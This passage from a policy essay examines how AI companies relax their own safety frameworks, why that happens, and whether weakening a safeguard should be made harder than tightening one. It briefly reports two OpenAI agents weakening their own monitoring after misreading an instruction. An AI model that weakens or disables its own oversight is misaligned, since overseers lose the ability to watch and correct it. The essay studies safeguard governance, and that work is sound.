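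The rule would be harder to apply to AI than to water pollution. A pollution limit is usually a number, so it is easy to tell when it has been loosened, but most AI commitments are written in prose. Of the 19 changes to Anthropic's policy listed earlier, three were not clearly a tightening or a loosening, and the fifth provision would send all three to the independent body. xAI's limit on lying would have been easy to protect, but few frameworks contain anything so precise.

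Officials also write the water permits, whereas AI companies write their own frameworks. If companies could not withdraw promises, they would have a reason to make few, and Anthropic's compliance document shows how little they might write. An anti-backsliding rule would therefore need a minimum standard, like the Clean Water Act's national guidelines.

### Whether the technology changes too fast for fixed standards

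Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, has argued against setting such standards in law. Gallagher summarises his view as being that SB 53 is arguably better for not prescribing what a framework must contain, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and technologists should lead. Ball also advised on a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), *Trust but Verify*, which describes an evidence dilemma in which acting too early may entrench ineffective policies but waiting may leave society exposed. It recommends letting companies design their own risk management, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and giving government bodies the power to verify it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive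 rules can.

Good evidence supports this view. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, starting by January 2027. According to Mowshowitz, AB 1 would lower the threshold for covered models from 10^26 operations to 10^25. Some of the changes companies made to their own frameworks were also improvements. OpenAI, for example, replaced its flawed 2023 method of testing safeguards. If a law had required that method, OpenAI might still be using it.

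Ayobami (2025) takes the opposing view in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, arguing that competing companies should never be left to decide whether to abandon vital protections. He wants regulators to define risk levels and attach mandatory actions to each, so that companies could not deploy a model at the third of four levels without adequate safeguards. His precedent is bank stress testing. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks devised the bad economic conditions they tested themselves against. The Federal Reserve now sets the scenarios, but banks may still use their own models to work out the effects.

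One of Ayobami's examples of a third-level ability was fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, which was also a threshold in Anthropic's policy at the time. Ten months later, Anthropic removed the threshold, just as it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached it. If the threshold had been law, it would have stayed in force. Ball's supporters could argue that the law would then have been outdated, and Ayobami's that it would have worked as intended. The answer depends on whether the threshold marked a real danger, and a company that faces heavy burdens for crossing it is poorly placed to judge that.

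Gallagher thinks Ball is probably right that policymakers should not write technical standards, but she does not want the companies to write them either. She points to accounting, where an expert nonprofit supervised by a federal regulator writes the standards that companies must follow. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a similar system of licensed private regulators for AI, and Hadfield later advised California on its November recommendations.

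Ball's argument is strongest against laws that specify what a safeguard must contain. An anti-backsliding rule specifies only the procedure for weakening one, so legislators would not need to know which test is best. But the independent body would need enough expertise to judge whether a change weakened a safeguard. The faster the technology moved, the more often companies would come to that body with good reasons for changing outdated text.

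A 30-day delay might be tolerable. Of Anthropic's four amendments since version 3.0, three included a relaxation or a change of unclear direction. With that delay, Anthropic would have had to publish those three drafts a month earlier than it did. Anthropic had discussed the much larger change in version 3.0 internally for about a year, so 30 days' public notice would have added little time.

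## What the cases have in common and where they differ

No AI law yet makes a safeguard harder to relax than to tighten, so how long a safeguard lasts depends mostly on the company that runs it. The table compares thirteen cases from the earlier sections. "Yes" in the fifth column means that relaxing the safeguard took more evidence, authority or time than tightening it.

| Case | Trigger | Release condition | Who decides | Harder to relax? | Relaxation announced? | What happened |
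|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4's ASL-3 protections | Anthropic could not rule out help with weapons | Finding that the model is below the threshold | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, in evidence | None made | Protections stayed on |
| Anthropic's commitment to pause | Safeguards fall behind the models | Amendment to the policy | Anthropic's Board | No | Yes, with reasons | Removed in February 2026 |
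| OpenAI's misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | High rating in cybersecurity | None stated | OpenAI | No | Yes, deep in the safety report | Released under a narrow reading |
| Google's reassessment of Deep Think | Material gain in performance | None stated | Google | No | Only when asked | Google cited the earlier model's tests |
| Meta's promise to stop development | Model uniquely enables a catastrophic attack | Amendment to the framework | Meta | No | New text published, change not pointed out | A stop is now optional |
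| xAI's limit on lying | Dishonesty rate of 50% or more | Lower score | xAI | No | Score published, limit not mentioned | Released at 71.9% |
| ChatGPT's mental health restrictions | Concern about distressed users | Problem "mitigated", with no test named | OpenAI | No | Yes, in advance | Adult content did not arrive |
| Claude Fable 5's biology filter | Tests showed significant help with weapons | More precise filter | Anthropic | No rule, but it took a new classifier | Yes | 85% fewer biology requests diverted |
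| Claude Code's permission prompts | Agent proposes a command | Approval | User | In design, not in practice | Not applicable | Users approved 97% |
| Monitoring of OpenAI's agents | On by default | None stated | In practice, the agent | No | Afterwards | Two agents weakened it |
| Hold on Astra | OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability | Sufficient safeguards | OpenAI Leadership | Yes, in evidence | Yes | Released after 27 days |
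| US export order on Anthropic's models | Undisclosed security concern | None published | Commerce Secretary | No | Yes, without clear reasons | Lifted after 18 days |
| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic wanted better security and alignment | Six weeks pass without an extension | Anthropic | No | End date announced at the start | In force in early December 2026 |

Claude Opus 4 and Astra are the clearest examples of a company making it harder for itself to relax safeguards. In both cases, suspicion was enough for the company to tighten safeguards, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026), and it then needed a positive argument for safety to relax them. But the same people could make either decision. No company in any of these cases needed a higher authority to relax its own safeguard than to tighten it.

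Companies bind their customers more tightly than they bind themselves. OpenAI, for example, restricts customers through age checks and an access programme for security researchers, and its support staff cannot override a failed identity check. Its chief executive, however, can overrule the Safety Advisory Group.

A government can also delay a model's release without making the restriction harder to lift than to impose. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that soon after the export order, OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request. In this case, the public knew that the delay was meant to allow time to assess the model's capabilities. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

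### How safeguards weaken, and under what pressure

Gallagher sorts the broken commitments into rules that companies evaded, ignored or changed. Dividing them further is useful because ways of breaking a commitment differ in the evidence they leave and the pressures that affect them.

| Route | Example | Main pressure | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the text | Anthropic's commitment to pause | Competition | Old and new versions |
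| Reading the text narrowly | GPT-5.3-Codex, Deep Think | Deciders bear the cost of stopping | Whatever the company explains |
| Redefining a threshold | Automated AI research | Ambiguous evidence | The new definition |
| Keeping a commitment in a non-binding document | Anthropic's two frameworks | Cost of legal penalties | Both documents |
| Letting a safeguard lapse in practice | Permission prompts | False alarms | Often nothing |

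Competition is the usual explanation for the edits. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns, so even a company founded with safety in mind would have to behave like the others. This explanation fits Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause, but not the rest of the same revision, in which the company promised to keep its expensive ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals did. Karnofsky also attributed the change mainly to faults in the old design.

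Narrow readings occur where the company that interprets the rule would also have to delay a product. OpenAI and Google were both in that position in February 2026. So was xAI, although its release of a model above its own limit was closer to a plain breach. A company in this position does not always read the rule narrowly. OpenAI was just as free to interpret its framework when it gave ChatGPT Agent the stricter treatment.

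Ambiguous evidence makes a threshold hard to keep, because the company has to keep arguing that its model is below it. Anthropic removed the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work two weeks after reporting that this capability was getting harder to rule out. Companies also redefine thresholds for good reasons, and some new definitions, like Meta's, are stricter. A new definition is much more suspicious when a model is about to cross the old threshold than when no model is near it.

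Anthropic's detailed commitments were in a voluntary policy before the law arrived, so it never moved them out of a binding document. It wrote a second, less detailed framework to comply with the law and left the commitments in the policy, where no penalty applied. The binding framework's duties are vaguer, but the grading sheets in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) show that it covers smaller disasters. It includes single incidents that kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage, whereas the voluntary policy reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence.

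False alarms weaken a safeguard without anyone deciding to change it. Claude Code users who approve 97 harmless commands out of 100 stop reading them, then write standing rules that approve the rest automatically. None of the five pressures explains why the two OpenAI agents weakened their monitoring. They misread an instruction, and nothing prevented them from acting on the mistake.

A company can also use several routes in turn. xAI exceeded its limit, then added wording that would have excused the release, then dropped the limit. Google relied on the earlier model's evaluations for Deep Think, and two months later its framework no longer required a full reassessment after every material gain. So a rule that closes one route may push companies towards another. California's SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its framework but lets it edit the framework freely, and a rule against edits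 would give companies more reason to interpret their frameworks narrowly.

### Gradual drift in other industries

Research on accidents suggests how competent people can weaken safeguards without intending to. The best-known study is of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, had advised against launching below 53°F because cold could affect the rubber O-rings that sealed the rockets' joints.

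According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan found from the records that NASA had a clear procedure for decisions and had consistently followed it, though she had expected to find managers who had knowingly broken the rules. Engineers had seen damage to the O-rings after earlier flights and had tried to fix it. Because the shuttle kept coming back, NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk. Each review started from what the previous one had accepted, so the standard fell without anyone deciding to lower it.

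Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, called this the normalization of deviance. She writes that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'", because the engineering analysis and successful flights had convinced people that it was safe to fly (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*).

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes the pressures behind such a drift. Workers have some freedom in how they do a job. Managers push them to cut costs, and they look for ways to save effort, so over time their behaviour moves towards the boundary of what is safe. Several layers of protection can hide this movement, because breaking one layer has no visible effect while the others hold. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. The people responsible for its design, cargo, passengers and timetable had each tried to save money or time, and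 none of them could see how their decisions combined.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are drifting in the same way. It identifies four mechanisms: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, organisational barriers that keep safety information from decision-makers, and weakening independent oversight. It draws on Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft. Its most important claim for safeguard design is that an organisation can follow all its safety procedures and still drift into disaster.

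The permission prompts are the closest match. Testers rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, even though nobody changed the rule. Each harmless approval made the next one easier.

Companies also judge new models against ones they have already accepted. Anthropic justified lighter biology limits on Claude Sonnet 5.5 partly by comparing it with Claude Opus 5. The Future of Life Institute notes that Meta compares each model with a "reference class" of similar ones to anticipate its risks and decide which assessments it needs. This is sensible if the company judged the earlier models correctly, but if it didn't, it will repeat the mistake.

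For both the 737 MAX and the updated Deep Think, the more the new product counted as the old one, the fewer checks it needed. Boeing sought approval for the MAX as a variant of the existing 737, which spared airlines expensive simulator training. Google treated the updated Deep Think as a model it had already evaluated.

Most changes to the frameworks, however, were not drift. People who drift do not notice that their standard has moved, but Anthropic's staff spent about a year discussing the end of its commitment to pause, and Karnofsky published the reasons. The change also does not fit what Barkett and colleagues call the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers weigh the benefits of breaking a safety rule and go ahead. Anthropic weighed the costs openly and changed the rule by the proper procedure. A remedy for drift, such as making people aware of it, would not have stopped a deliberate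 decision.

OpenAI's response to the break-in at Hugging Face also differs from NASA's response to damaged O-rings. NASA kept flying after it saw the damage, whereas OpenAI tightened its monitoring and security, and named the break-in as one of two developments that had underscored the growing risks. The comparison may be less favorable to OpenAI in a few years, because it expects to loosen some of these protections, and a long period without another incident would make that easier to justify, whether or not the danger had passed.

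Of the four mechanisms, Barkett and colleagues consider the erosion of independent oversight perhaps the most advanced in AI. But AI companies had little independent oversight to begin with, and some have since added a little. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to approve outside reviewers. The paper makes a stronger case about who writes and enforces the rules, where it compares the companies' frameworks with the arrangement under which Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for their own regulator.

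NASA's engineers could also inspect the O-rings for damage after each flight. An AI company that weakens a biology filter has no such part to inspect, and may not learn that the change was unsafe until someone has used the model to do harm. Rasmussen writes that no control system performs better than "its measuring channel". For rare and catastrophic misuse, that channel is mostly pre-release testing, so a company could move past the safe boundary without even the ambiguous warnings that NASA had.

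These studies cannot show how likely a disaster is. Barkett and colleagues chose accidents that investigators had documented thoroughly, and acknowledge that their cases show "how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure". They also cite a review of 33 studies that found consistent evidence of the same mechanisms in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. Finding the mechanisms in all five industries makes them more plausible in AI, but it also means that many organisations have them and have not had a disaster.

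Rasmussen's preferred remedy is to make the boundary of safe operation explicit and visible, so that people can learn to work near it. He thinks this may be safer than a very wide margin, which tends to shrink unpredictably under pressure. xAI's limit on lying was explicit, but the company still exceeded it and later removed it. In *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a later computer simulation of his theory, the boundary that people accept also moves. Pressure for better performance shifts it until the organisation operates at very high risk.

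### What the AI Safety Index found

The broadest outside assessment of these changes is the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute published in July. It covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, research, news reports and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades.

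No company scored higher than Anthropic's C+. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally when danger approached, in some cases by making the pledges depend on competitors.

The companies' own texts support this finding, though some of the four changes go further than others. Anthropic removed its commitment entirely, while OpenAI still promises to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards.

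The Index is less convincing about causes. According to its summary, the reviewers argued that these retreats "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but in the detailed findings this is one reviewer's judgement and concerns only Anthropic. The dates only partly support it. Only Meta's change came after Anthropic removed its commitment in February 2026. OpenAI had added its competitor clause in April 2025, and Google DeepMind had stopped mentioning a hold by September 2025.

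Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey. Mistral, which came last and did not answer, objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights. These problems matter little for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new texts, but they matter more for the grades, which depend on the reviewers' judgement. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

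The grades are also less precise than they look. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is a C in the summary table and a C+ in the text. The sheet on xAI's safety framework used the August 2025 version, although xAI had revised it at the end of that year. Most of the tightening at OpenAI and Anthropic that followed the Hugging Face break-in came after the cutoff for evidence.

### Whether a hard release discourages tightening

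The main objection to an asymmetric rule is that people will hesitate to apply a safeguard they cannot easily remove. Suppose a company planning for the next 12 months suspects that a model is dangerous. A safeguard costs c a month and, if the danger is real, prevents harm worth 5c a month. Let p be the chance that the danger is real.

1. If the danger is real, the safeguard stays on all year. It averts 60c of harm and costs 12c, a net gain of 48c.
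2. If it is a false alarm that the company can clear in 3 months, the safeguard costs 3c and averts nothing.
3. Tightening pays when p × 48c is greater than (1 − p) × 3c. That means 51p must be greater than 3, so p must be above about 6%.
4. If clearing a false alarm takes all 12 months, it costs 12c. Then 60p must be greater than 12, so p must be above 20%.

The slower release more than triples how likely the danger must be before the company should tighten. If the danger is 10% likely, a company should tighten if it has the quick release but not if it has the slow one. Between the two thresholds, the slow-release rule would reduce protection, although it is meant to increase it.

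The objection assumes the quick review is reliable. Suppose it wrongly clears a dangerous model half the time, and the model then runs unprotected for the remaining nine months. The table shows the expected gain from tightening, compared with doing nothing.

| Chance that the danger is real | Quick, reliable release | Quick release, wrong half the time | 12-month release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1c | 0.3c | −6c |
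| 20% | 7.2c | 3.6c | 0 |
| 50% | 22.5c | 13.5c | 18c |

With the unreliable review, the quick release is still better when the probability of danger is below one-third, and the slow release is better above that. A ratchet is therefore most useful when the suspicion is strong. It is most likely to backfire with weak suspicions, which are the ones precautionary activation is meant for.

Gathering more evidence need not take much longer. In the earlier repeated-testing calculation, requiring two all-clears in a row lengthened the average wait for a safe model from 1.1 months to 2.3. Here, that would raise the point at which tightening is worthwhile from 2.2% to 4.6%, which would discourage tightening modestly but greatly reduce random errors.

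Cheaper safeguards also weaken the objection. If the cost fell to 3.5% of its original level, as the computing cost of Anthropic's biology filter did, tightening would be worthwhile when the chance of danger exceeded 0.7%, even with a 12-month release. Greater harm also lowers the threshold. If the safeguard averted harm of 1,000c a month, tightening with the slow release would be worthwhile at a 0.1% chance of danger. But a company that expected to bear only 1/200 of that harm would count it as 5c, and would again wait until the chance of danger was 20%. For catastrophic risks, the deterrent to tightening comes largely from the difference between the harm to the company and the harm to everyone else.

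### Automatic triggers and pressure on the finding

One reply to this objection is that a company should not have a choice. If a rule requires the safeguard for any model past a certain threshold, nobody can decide against it because it would be hard to remove later. This works for a reactor, where a sensor reading starts the shutdown. For most AI thresholds, someone at the company has to judge whether a model has passed, and that person can take the difficulty of removing the safeguard into account when making the judgment.

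Karnofsky's account of the pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous abilities is direct evidence for this. He did not think anyone had made an unreasonable call, but pressure can also influence reasonable ones. When the evidence is unclear, several answers are reasonable, and a company is tempted to choose the least burdensome. Anthropic's August estimate of how much AI had sped up its research was just under the threshold. The estimate may have been honest and even correct, but outsiders had to rely on a company with an interest in the answer.

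OpenAI's hold on Astra and Anthropic's use of ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 are evidence on the other side. Each company acted on a suspicion about a model it wanted to sell, and OpenAI then confirmed a finding that made release harder.

The difference may be how much the finding would disrupt the company's business. Both companies could sell these models once the safeguards were in place, whereas the findings Karnofsky describes might have stopped Anthropic's development for years. A few cases cannot settle this, but they suggest that a safeguard that is hard to remove deters a company less than one that stops it from doing business.

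A numerical trigger leaves less room for judgement, but the pressure can then shift to how the company responds. xAI published a score over its limit and released the model anyway. A company can also reset an automatic alert after it goes off, as Google DeepMind's framework now allows in some cases.

To prevent this, someone who is not responsible for the product's launch would have to control both the finding and the response. Barkett and colleagues recommend giving safety staff the authority to stop a release and barring the managers responsible for that release from overruling them. They would also require written answers to safety objections and new evidence of safety for each generation of models. The Future of Life Institute similarly recommends that OpenAI's leadership lose its power to override the Safety Advisory Group.
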